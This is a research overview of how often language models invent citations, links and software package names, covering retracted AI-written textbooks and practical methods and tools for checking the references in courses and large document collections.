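Naboulsi's third added instruction had the opposite effect. It told the model to say so plainly if it was not certain that a source existed. The share of answers with a fabricated citation fell from 29% to 8% for obscure but real works, and from 55% to 14% for questions that had no correct source. But the share of answers that cited anything also fell, from 68% to 32%, so an author who adds this instruction should expect fewer sources overall, as well as fewer invented ones.

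In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, models gave 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly told them not to cite anything, and none of the answers contained a citation. The paper is wrong to conclude from this that models invent citations only on request.

The rate of invention also depends on software settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Spracklen and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more invented packages. A low temperature doesn't solve the problem, because an invented name can be the model's most probable answer. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had led to an invention and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, always taking the most probable token lowered the invention rate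 for Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%.

### Access to sources

Models rarely invent citations when they can choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models received records of real papers and cited about ten of them per answer. For every model, at most 1.2% of citations in the first round matched none of the records. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.36%. In the ten-model audit, where it cited from memory, it invented 22.8% of its citations even by the looser rule. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless having the records helped.

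Open web search is less dependable because the model has to find the right page and copy the details correctly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers. Each model received a paper's title and first author and had to write its entry in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists. The models had web search and used it for 97% of the entries, but only 51% of entries were correct in every field.

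Every prompt named a real paper, so this experiment measures wrong details rather than invented works. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing and 1.8% fabricated. Accuracy still depended on how well known the paper was. The models got 93% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Search did not fully make up for gaps in memory, or these figures would be much closer together. Gemini came closest to making up for them, with 83% on the recent papers, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude.

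*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that retrieval cut the rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. This was the largest reduction among the methods it compared, but about one name in nine was still invented.

### Refusals and units

A model can lower its fabrication rate by declining to answer. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and had a rate of 13.0%. Opus therefore gave fewer invented references than Sonnet, but each reference it gave was more likely to be invented.

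Churilov's results for GPT-5.4-mini show the same effect. Of the five models, it had the highest rate of invented packages per package mention, 5.02%, and the lowest per answer, 2.15%. Refusals can produce this pattern. Suppose two models each receive 100 prompts. Model A answers them all and names one package each time, four of them invented, so its rate is 4% by either measure. Model B refuses 50 prompts and names one package in each of the other 50 answers, three of them invented. Its rate is 6% per mention but only 3% per answer, because refusals count as answers without invented packages.

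GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those prompts raises its rate to about 3.1% of answers and moves it from first place to third. The rest of the difference comes from the number of packages in each answer, since an answer with five invented names counts five times in one rate and once in the other. Churilov set the model to its minimum reasoning effort to save money, and it may refuse less at other settings.

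The measured rate also depends on what is counted. Python's standard library modules come with the language and so have no reason to be on PyPI. If a checker treats their names as missing packages, the rate in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* rises from 24.7% to 32.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch classed 1.8% of BibTeX fields as fabricated, and an entry has about eight fields that can be checked. If no entry had more than one fabricated field, about 15% of entries would contain one.

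For someone writing a course, the total number of invented references matters more than the rate per reference. Gemini's deep research agent gave 113 links per report, so its rate of 13.3% means about 15 were invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per report and invented one or two of them. If each package name independently had a 4% chance of being invented, a tutorial naming 20 packages would have a 56% chance of including at least one invented name. The real chance is probably lower for a beginners' course, which mostly uses popular packages, and higher for a course on new or specialised tools.

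## What is known about published textbooks and courses

The rates above are for unedited text, but students and programmers mostly read published material. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the references in published technical courses are fabricated. As of early December 2026, there is no large audit of references on course platforms or in open textbooks, programming books or AI-written documentation. The direct evidence comes from a few books that readers and journalists checked and one course that its own makers checked.

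### A retracted machine learning textbook

The best-documented case is *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, a textbook by Govindakumar Madhavan, the founder of an AI company. The academic publisher Springer Nature released it in April 2025. It is written for students and newcomers to the field and comes with video lectures. The 257-page e-book cost $169.

Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions in science, checked 18 of the 46 citations in a Springer Nature book on machine learning and found that two-thirds of the 18 either did not exist or had substantial errors (*Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations*, 2025). A researcher had contacted the site after Google Scholar notified him that the book cited him and he saw that the cited works did not exist.

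Three of the researchers named in the citations confirmed errors, each of a different kind. Dimitris Kalles had not written the work credited to him. Aaron Courville co-wrote the textbook *Deep Learning*, but the section that the citation placed on pages 194–201 "doesn't seem to exist". Yehuda Dar had written the paper credited to him, but it was an arXiv preprint and had never appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, the source given in the book.

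Springer Nature then checked all 46 references and could not verify 25 of them (54%). According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations*, those 25 include 12 that its journalists had already found. Twelve is two-thirds of 18, so Dar's preprint, a real work listed with the wrong venue, is probably among them. The 25 are therefore best described as unmatched. Most are probably fabricated, because a large publisher should be able to find real works on a subject as popular as machine learning.

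When Retraction Watch asked Madhavan whether he had used a language model to write the book, he did not answer. He asked for another week or two to respond fully and said it is hard to tell reliably whether text is AI-generated, because even human writing can appear "AI-like". Springer Nature requires authors to declare any use of AI beyond basic copy editing, and the book has no such declaration. The number of bad references makes AI use likely, but nobody has confirmed it.

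By 26 June 2025, readers had accessed the book 3,782 times. On 2 July, Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, asked her university's library to pause access to it, and by 14 July the library had removed it from the catalogue. That month, Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature was retracting the book. According to the retraction notice, the publisher and the series editor no longer have confidence in the book's reliability, and Madhavan had not stated explicitly whether he agreed with the retraction. The book's website is still up, with every chapter marked as retracted. VitalSource, an online shop for e-textbooks, has listed the retracted edition for $62.70.

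Springer Nature did not tell the journalists how its editors had enforced the AI policy for this book. Reviewers of academic books have traditionally read only the proposal and one chapter, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026), so they could easily miss a bad reference list in another chapter. In the month the book came out, the publisher announced a tool that screens manuscripts for irrelevant references, in *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature's growing portfolio* (2025). The tool might not have caught this book's invented references, because an invented title usually fits the topic well.

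### Other books

Springer Nature also published *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, a book whose chapters have different authors. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac analysed two chapters for The Times' *Publisher under fire after ‘fake’ citations found in AI ethics guide* (2025), using BibCheck, a tool for finding fabricated references. He could not match at least 11 of the 21 citations in one chapter or 8 of the 11 in the other. One citation named a "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist. Nathan Camp of New Mexico State University reviewed the book separately and found some entries that seemed chimeric, combining details of different real papers. Another six chapters appeared to be accurate.

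Other published books probably contain invented citations too. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2025 Michał Wójcik, a research integrity specialist, wrote a program that identified several books with nonexistent citations. A reader of the site also pointed out chatbot phrases in an Elsevier book on electric vehicles, such as "Certainly, here's an extended version of the proposed approach". Those phrases suggest that authors pasted in a model's answers without reading them closely, but they don't show whether the book's references are real.

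Springer Nature carried out 210 investigations into books in 2025, equivalent to 1.4% of the roughly 14,500 books it published that year. This figure can't be used to estimate what share of its books contain invented sources, because the investigations also cover plagiarism, unverified authorship and other problems, and some may concern books from earlier years. The number of investigations rose from 124 in 2022 to 207 in 2023 and has stayed at about that level since, rather than rising steadily as AI writing spread.

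Self-published books have no publisher to check them. Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* (August 2023) listed programming among the Amazon categories where AI-generated titles had already appeared. FlowingData (2026), summarising an article in *The New York Times*, says that two business school professors counted about 100,000 new e-books a month on Amazon in 2022 and more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. They found that AI had affected nonfiction most, though they had expected it to be romance. Amazon said its internal figures showed less growth but did not release them. Neither report covers how many of the books cite sources or how many of those sources exist.

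### Courses and documentation

Some courses are taught with AI-written material, but almost nothing is known about its references. Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025) describes a coding class at the University of Staffordshire in England, where slides appeared to be AI-written and an AI voice narrated some of them. The class had 41 students and was part of a government-funded apprenticeship programme, according to Futurism's *Clown College*. Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated* reports that students became suspicious because of inconsistent language, odd file names and a voiceover whose accent changed abruptly. They complained to the university, but the material reportedly stayed in use. Nobody has published an audit of the references in those slides.

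Microsoft says it uses AI to generate some of the text and code examples on Microsoft Learn, its site for technical documentation and training, and that more articles will contain such material over time. No one has published a count of invented links or commands on the site. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' review of AI agents' documentation edits, but its result is a share of edits, and one edit can contain many references or none.

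Only one course, a professional training programme on AI agents, has a reported count of invalid references. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) describes using AI to draft the course's chapters and then running automated checks on them. The "cross-chapter integrity" check found no invalid references among 268.

The check's name suggests that it covered references from one chapter to another. A course can pass such a check even if every paper it cites is invented. The paper does not explain what would have made a reference invalid, or mention looking any references up in an outside database. The people who ran the check also built the course. The plan required experts to sign off on the content, but the paper says that the records do not yet fully show that they did.

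Even if all 268 references had been to outside sources, finding no invented ones would leave some uncertainty about the method that produced them. If each reference had an independent 1.1% chance of being invented, the method would still produce a set of 268 with no invented references about one time in twenty.

A US accounting body also accredited the programme for continuing education, and three learners who studied its material passed an exam set by the chip company Nvidia. But the accreditation covered the programme's design and delivery, and a learner can pass an exam without opening the further reading.

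### Why the raw rates do not carry over

The raw rates of invented citations, links and package names are a poor substitute for data on published textbooks and courses, partly because authors may edit what AI writes. They can remove nearly all the invented references by looking up every one, and the raw rate applies only if they look up none. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied BibTeX entries without checking them and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a copied entry may come from a reliable database, but they suggest that editing varies a lot from person to person. Nobody seems to have asked course authors the same questions.

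Selection could also make the rate in published courses higher or lower than the rate in experiments. An experiment gives every model the same prompts and counts every answer, while course authors choose the subject, the model and which drafts to publish. The known cases are even less representative because they mostly come from tips. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (November 2025) noted that tips about papers and books with fake references had risen steeply that year. Textbooks whose references are all real don't prompt such tips, so the 54% in Madhavan's book is almost certainly far above the average.

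Many courses also cite very little. Of the 16 chapters in Madhavan's book, five have no reference list and another four seem to list only one work. One of the five is about software libraries, which makes it an obvious place to find an invented package name, but an audit of reference lists alone would skip it. If half of all courses cite nothing, a fabrication rate per reference would leave them out, and a rate per course would count them as free of fabrications.

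### The chance of at least one fabrication

Suppose a course has 40 references, and each has the same probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are real is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 40 times, so the chance of at least one fabrication is:

1 − (1 − p)^40

With a low p of 0.14%, the share of fabricated references in the published survey papers that İlter re-audited, the chance is about 5%. With a high p of 4%, which is close to the raw rates that Churilov measured for package names, it is about 80%. The result therefore depends heavily on p, but neither value of p was measured on courses, and the true rate is unknown.

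The formula also assumes fabrications are spread evenly, but in practice they cluster. An author who pastes in one unchecked reading list will probably paste in others. In the book on generative AI, two chapters contained at least 19 unmatched references, while six others seemed to have none.

Fabricated references also cluster in research papers. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched 5,225 papers on computing education, which are about teaching rather than for learners. They confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, including seven in one paper. If the 30 had been scattered at random over even 1,000 papers, they would usually have been in 29 or 30 different ones.

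If fabricated references are clustered in a few courses, the share of courses affected can be much lower. Suppose 40% of the references in one course out of ten are fabricated, and the other nine courses have no fabrications. The average rate is still 4%, but only about 10% of courses contain a fabrication, instead of the 80% given by the formula. For any given average, differences between courses lower the share affected, so the formula's results are better read as upper limits. The affected courses also contain more fabrications, about 16 each in this example, so a reader who finds one has reason to suspect the rest of the list.

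### A study that would measure the rate

To measure how often published textbooks and courses cite invented sources, researchers would need a random sample instead of a collection of complaints. They could ask publishers and platforms for full lists of their releases in a given year, then sample separately from textbooks, online courses, self-published books and documentation. The sample should include material that cites nothing, so that the study can report how common it is.

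Researchers can feasibly obtain the material. A study described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy examined 14,419 self-published genre books from Amazon. The researchers got some of them by borrowing or by asking the authors for copies. The study looked at AI-written text and did not check references.

Finding out which courses AI wrote would be harder, because authors may not say, as Madhavan's case shows. The study could avoid relying on their answers by using courses from before late 2022 as a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did with scientific papers.

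Denny and colleagues offer a careful way to judge each reference. After automated searches narrowed their list to 464 candidates, people looked for each one online, and a second reviewer checked those with no credible record. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it also contained provably false information, such as a page number on which no paper in the proceedings begins, so their count is a minimum. It also leaves out some fabrications because, among the references that a program could not match to the ACM's library, they followed up only those that seemed to cite computing education venues. A study of courses could avoid this gap by having people check a random sample of all references, including links, commands and package names, and could also record the date of every lookup.

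The sample has to be large because fabrications cluster in certain courses. Suppose 4% of references are fabricated and researchers want to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If fabrications were independent, they would need about 1,500 references, or 37 courses with 40 references each. If one course in ten were careless, as in the example above, they would need about 580 courses and 23,000 references. Checking every reference in a course adds little, because a few are enough to show whether its author was careless. Checking ten references in each of 650 courses would be about as precise and take fewer than a third as many lookups. To find the share of courses with at least one fabrication, the researchers would still have to check some courses in full.

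## Checking the references in a course before release

An editor or instructor can find out whether a course cites invented sources by looking up every reference in it. A program can do most of the checking. In İlter's re-audit of survey papers, automatic lookups confirmed 93% of 9,281 references. At that rate, a person would need to examine about three references in a course with 40, and probably more if the course cites many web pages and tools.

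As an example, take a short tutorial on cleaning up a reference list with a language model. It has four references:

1. An entry for the Self-Refine paper, with the right arXiv number but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title.
2. A citation of Rao and Callison-Burch's study of BibTeX entries, for the claim that models get the DOI wrong more often than any other field.
3. The command `pip install package-x`.
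4. A link to a help page for a reference manager.

The first resembles the chimeric entry that İlter found in a survey paper, and the claim in the second also comes from a real paper. The other two are hypothetical.

### Listing the references

The list should come from the file the author wrote the course in, because a PDF can garble references. When İlter first extracted references from PDFs, the space after some DOIs disappeared, so his program looked up the DOI and the text that followed as a single code and found nothing.

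References also appear outside the reading list, so the editor should search the text and code for links, import statements and install commands. Churilov's program read only the first name after `pip install` and missed packages listed in requirements files or installed with other tools, such as `uv`, `poetry` and `yarn`. An editor should search for these as well.

### Looking up a paper or book

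This sequence, adapted from İlter's, begins with the checks that need the least judgement.

1. Resolve the identifier. For a DOI, query the DOI system itself, which covers every agency that issues DOIs. For an arXiv number, query arXiv.
2. Compare the title registered under that identifier with the cited title. Authors sometimes rename a paper on arXiv, so compare the title of the first version too.
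3. If this does not confirm the reference, search for the whole citation in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and for the title in OpenAlex, an open index that also covers works without a Crossref DOI.
4. Compare the authors in the record with the cited authors.
5. Search the web and the publisher's own pages for anything still unconfirmed.
6. Read the entry next to whatever turned up, and decide.

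İlter compared authors only for references that the earlier steps had not confirmed. An editor checking a single course has time to compare the authors for every reference.

His program scores titles by Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many single characters must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one title into the other. A score of at least 85% is a match, and a score between 50% and 85% is a partial match. The program also requires every word of five or more letters in the cited title, apart from common function words, to have a close counterpart in the record. Without that rule, two titles could match despite differing in one key word.

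The tutorial's first entry shows how rough the similarity score is. The real title, "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", has 52 characters, and the words added in the entry bring it to 63. One common formula divides the 11 added characters by the length of the longer title, which gives a similarity of 1 − 11/63, or 83%. Another divides them by the combined length of both titles, which gives 1 − 11/115, or 90%. The entry is a partial match by the first formula and a full match by the second. Checking the authors shows that the reference is chimeric, because arXiv's record lists Madaan and colleagues instead of the people in the entry. The second reference passes because its title and both authors match the record.

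İlter kept the two thresholds from an earlier version of his audit. *CiteCheck* (2026), which describes an automatic citation checker, instead chose its thresholds using 190 citations and tested them on another 792. An editor with one course has too few references to choose and test thresholds this way, and should use the existing ones only to decide what to read first.

Partial matches deserve as much attention as references with no match. İlter's first round of lookups classed eight of the 13 fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five others had titles so altered that the search didn't lead to the real work, so the program had no authors to compare. İlter found those references by reading the entries.

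### When a lookup fails

İlter's program never treats a failed lookup as evidence that a work doesn't exist. A lookup can fail because a server is down, blocks automated requests or limits their number. During his audit, the computer science index DBLP blocked his program's requests, and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. His program labels a reference "not found" only if every lookup finished and no title reached 50% similarity. If any lookup failed and the others were inconclusive, it labels the reference "not checked", and someone has to try again.

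Even a reference that a search cannot find is usually not fabricated. Of the 138 references that İlter did not find in his second round of searches, only seven were fabricated. Most of the rest were real papers, web pages and reports, or entries that his program had damaged while extracting them.

A web search can make an invented work seem real by turning up pages that cite it. Tay warns that library systems can even turn such a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. Only the work itself, or the publisher's page for it, can confirm the reference.

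### Tools that flag or correct citations

Several free tools automate these lookups. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, including wrong details and invented works.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
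| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

About half of the flags from four of the tools were false alarms, and more than two-thirds of HalRef's were. The share of false alarms would be higher in a course with few bad references. These tools are useful for finding references to check, but an editor who deleted everything they flagged would lose many good sources.

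Language models can also check references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on a large set of real and deliberately faulty BibTeX entries. Without search, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty entries but also flagged 41% of the correct ones. With search access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, it caught 97% of the faulty entries and flagged 48% of the correct ones, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search returned no match. Most models were also too quick to flag papers published after their training data ended, which is a drawback for courses on new tools.

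The best results came from running a rule-based program first and giving a language model only the entries the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method caught 99% of the faulty entries and flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance. In a course with 39 real references and one invented one, a false alarm rate of 3.7% would lead to one or two needless checks, compared with about 19 at a rate of 48%.

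A general chatbot can do a first check for free. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, provide prompts for checking first that a work exists and then that its details are right. They tested the prompts on 100 citations from student dissertations, after planting ten nonexistent works and ten entries with corrupted details among them. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten nonexistent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught all but one, whose title resembled a real one. They don't report how many of the 80 untouched citations the models flagged, so it isn't clear how much a person would still have to check.

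Other tools correct entries instead of flagging them. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, which takes an identifier or title and fetches a record from publishers' and other databases without using a language model. In their main test, models compared these records with entries they had written earlier and revised them. The share of entries with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. When two of the models instead searched the web and called clibib in the same step, 4.8% of their correct fields became wrong.

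An editor would probably see a smaller improvement. In the main test, clibib looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the researchers' own data, but an editor has only the details in the draft. The researchers had also used clibib to build much of the answer key. When models called clibib themselves, 18% of lookups for AI papers found nothing, compared with 3% for quantum computing, because many workshop papers and preprints have no DOI.

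Automatic correction can also hide signs that a source was never read. Given the arXiv number in the tutorial's first entry, clibib would fetch the real Self-Refine record, and a model would probably replace the invented authors with the real ones. The entry would then be correct even if the tutorial's author had never read the paper. An editor should therefore keep a list of corrected entries and check that each source supports the text.

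### Packages

To check an install command, an editor should look up the package in its registry rather than run the command, which could install malware. Churilov checked Python packages through two separate interfaces to PyPI, and JavaScript packages through npm's own registry and the package database deps.dev. An editor can follow his rule of repeating a "not found" lookup at least 12 hours later.

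If the package exists, the editor should compare its creation date with the date of the text. The npm registry records when each package was created, and on PyPI the date of the earliest uploaded file is a good substitute. Churilov checked 2,464 suspect names this way. Of these, 161 belonged to packages older than the model's answer, so the model had not invented them. Another 25 belonged to packages someone registered after the answer, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

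Suppose a model wrote the example tutorial on 3 March. Both PyPI services find `package-x`, but its first file dates from 20 March, so the model invented the name, even though the command now works. The editor should remove the command and find out which package the tutorial's code needs. If nobody recorded when the model wrote the text, the date of the earliest saved version of the file is the latest date the model could have written it.

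If a package's maintainers have deleted its early files, PyPI's earliest visible date will be too late, and a real package may look like a recent registration. An older package may also be unusable, because npm replaces some malicious packages with placeholders under the same name. The editor should read the package's page to check that the package does what the tutorial describes, and search for its name in OSV, a public database that includes known malicious packages.

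### Links

For links, Rao and colleagues released a program called urlhealth, which automates their check of the Wayback Machine. It labels each link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. A link is labelled unknown if the site gives an unclear response, such as "access forbidden", or none at all.

Suppose the help page in the tutorial's fourth reference returns "not found", but the archive has a copy from 2023. The editor should open the copy to check that it isn't a saved error page. If it isn't, the editor can treat the link as dead and look for the page's new address. If there were no copy, urlhealth would label the link likely hallucinated, and the editor could ask the site's owner about it.

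The researchers also let three models use urlhealth to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude the unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. If 11% of those were dead, as in the researchers' browser test of unclear links, another 1% to 2% of all links would be broken.

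A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called urlhealth but often kept proposing links that it had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers were broken. A course team that lets a model repair its own links should therefore run urlhealth again on the finished text.

### Finding the passage that supports the claim

The tutorial's second reference has passed every check so far. The tutorial cites Rao and Callison-Burch for the claim that models get the DOI wrong more often than any other field. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system for research groups, cites the same study for this claim. To check that the study supports the claim, the editor has to open it and find the relevant passage.

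In the study's own results, the issue number was the least accurate field, at 72.0%, followed by the DOI at 75.5%. The issue number was also the least accurate for each of the three models. The sentence that calls the DOI the worst field comes from the overview of earlier research and describes other people's findings. The tutorial should either change the claim or cite that research. A search for "DOI" and "worst" would have found the sentence and seemed to confirm the claim, so the editor also needs to read the surrounding text.

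When a course cites a figure from a paper, the editor should check which model, year or condition the figure describes, because a number can appear in the paper and still be misattributed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

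Unsupported claims are common in models' answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Newer models may do better, but these rates are far higher than the rates of invented links in the previous sections. Reading a source takes much longer than looking it up, so Ali and Elawady suggest starting with the citations that support the main claims.

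Language models can help sort the rest. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight models 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. The researchers had deliberately altered many of the claims. In one pair, the claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The cited page, from an online calculus textbook, is on the right topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

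On average, the models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly all of the claims that were the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims, which would mean between 7 and 17 false alarms in a course with 36 sound citations. The most expensive model was not clearly better than the others at judging support. All the pairs came from one long report, so the rates could be quite different for a technical course.

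Checking whether a source supports a claim is also hard in law, where courts and lawyers cite specific pages. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models struggled to verify that a citation supported its passage, even when they knew which legal source to check. An editor can clear up a false alarm with a few minutes of reading, but a wrong claim that the model accepts may reach students. For the most important claims, a person should find the supporting passage and save it with the draft so that a second reader can check it quickly.

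### Citing by record number

An author can avoid much of this work by never letting the model write a reference. Tay describes a method in four steps:

1. Software searches a database and gives each record it finds a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model writes the text using only these labels. For the example tutorial, it might write "A model can improve its own draft by criticising it [R1]".
3. A program checks that every label belongs to a record from the search. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
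4. The program replaces each label with the stored reference.

If R1 is the database's record for Self-Refine, the tutorial will credit the paper to Madaan and colleagues, because the names come from the record and not from the model.

Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to work in a similar way. An automatic checker matched 93 of them, including 14 with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with problems such as missing DOIs or outdated titles. With no invented references in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is well below the rates for models citing from memory.

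With this method, if the database has the wrong year for a paper, the course will too, and a false record in the database would pass the check. The model can also cite R1 for a statement it took from R2, or exaggerate what R1 found. *MuninAI* itself uses tagged references, and justifies them with the claim about DOIs that its source does not support.

The same approach could work for links and packages. Rao and colleagues suggest restricting a model to addresses of pages it has visited, though they did not test this. A course team could also keep a list of packages it has checked and let the model choose only from those. Someone would still have to recheck the links and packages before each new edition, because pages disappear and packages change owners.

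## Auditing a large collection without mistaking checker errors for fabrications

An editor checking a single course can read every entry that a program flags. With thousands of documents, that takes too long, and the program's mistakes can outnumber the fabrications. Suppose a checker catches every fabricated reference but also flags 1% of the real ones. If 4% of the references are fabricated, it flags about 5%, which is close to the true rate. If only 0.14% are fabricated, it flags about 1.1%, roughly eight times the true rate.

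### How 17% became 0.14%

In January, İlter (2026) reported in *The 17% Gap* that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms", meaning he could not trace them to any existing work. A question from Rafał Wrona prompted him to re-examine the figure. In November he published a re-audit of the same papers, taking the references from their source files instead of their PDFs. He found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 references he could check, or 0.14%.

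The first program had copied the text of each PDF, picked out identifiers and titles, and looked them up. Most of its errors arose before it looked anything up:

- It misread DOIs. Of the 154 phantoms it had blamed on broken DOIs, 116 had extra text stuck to the end of the DOI and 33 had the end missing.
- It lost the spaces in some titles, so they no longer resembled the real ones.
- It treated scraps of tables, captions and broken lines as citations. For 208 of the 939 phantoms, the source files contain no matching reference at all.
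- It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers hold 3,079 references, a third of the collection, and nine of the 13 fabrications.

İlter then traced all 939 phantoms. Automatic lookups confirmed that the cited work existed for 652 of them. Another 42 were real works with faulty details, sources such as web pages, or references that the program had failed to check. He reviewed 37 by hand and found no fabrications. The remaining 208 were the scraps. The first audit had therefore flagged hundreds of real works and missed every fabrication.

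The paper attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to extraction faults and classed only 48 of them, under 1% of all citations, as pure inventions, yet it kept the rest in the headline figure. It even argued that 17% was too low, because some citations labelled "unknown" were probably phantoms too. İlter has withdrawn that argument and a projection that citation errors would build up from one generation of surveys to the next.

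He had also set the program's thresholds using a sample of 100 citations. At a true fabrication rate of 0.14%, about 87% of such samples would contain no fabricated citations, so he probably couldn't tell from the sample whether the program would catch one.

The new figure is uncertain too. If fabrications were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.08% to 0.25%, but 11 of the 13 were in two papers, so the real uncertainty is larger. İlter based most of his verdicts on the records his program found and his own knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. Nobody independently checked his verdicts.

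### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a checker works. Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags.

The automated first pass of İlter's re-audit produced 49 candidates, five of which were fabricated. He found eight more fabrications because he also read the partial matches. The first pass therefore had a precision of 5/49, or about 10%, and a recall of 5/13, or 38%. The true recall may be lower, since nobody knows how many fabrications he missed. If he had reported all 49 candidates as fabrications, the rate would have been 0.54%, almost four times his final figure. If he had checked only those 49 by hand, the rate would have been 0.06%, less than half his final figure.

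If an auditor can estimate both numbers, the true count is:

flagged references × precision ÷ recall

Here that gives 49 × (5/49) ÷ (5/13) = 13.

A checker's precision on one collection doesn't carry over to a collection with a different share of bad references. RefChecker's precision was 47% in Badalova and Mayr's test, where about a third of the references had problems. If it made errors at the same rates in a collection where 0.14% of references were fabricated, only about one flag in 370 would be right.

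Large audits need people to review the citations a program flags. *GhostCite* ran a program over 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The program flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They judged 739 (29%) invalid, but some of those cited real works with wrong details.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used a program to check citations in 17,842 language-processing papers. It flagged citations in 2,950 papers, and hand checks confirmed at least one fabrication in 295 of those. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a fabrication, so auditors can use the number of flags to decide which papers to check first.

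| Minimum flags in a paper | Papers to check | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Precision | Share of the 295 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |

Checking only papers with at least two flags would cut the work by about three-quarters but miss 123 of the 295 papers. The method works because fabrications often come in groups and false alarms usually don't. It works less well when extraction goes wrong for a whole document. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used program for extracting references, sometimes recovered only about ten of a paper's 50 references when the list ran over several pages. They fixed this by first locating the reference list with another program.

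### When the database is wrong

False alarms can also come from the records a checker relies on. In their audit of computing education papers, Denny and colleagues (September 2026) looked for references whose authors did not match the ACM's record of the cited paper, and examined 828 apparent mismatches by hand. The most common cause, in 229 cases, was an error in the ACM's own data. The PDF showed a correct reference, but the database had dropped or altered part of it. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

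Another 225 cases had errors in the author list, mostly missing names. These and 239 references with no matching title made up the 464 candidates. Of those, 30 proved to be fabricated, and they appeared in 14 papers. Precision was therefore 6%, partly because the researchers counted a reference as fabricated only if they had proof that some detail was false.

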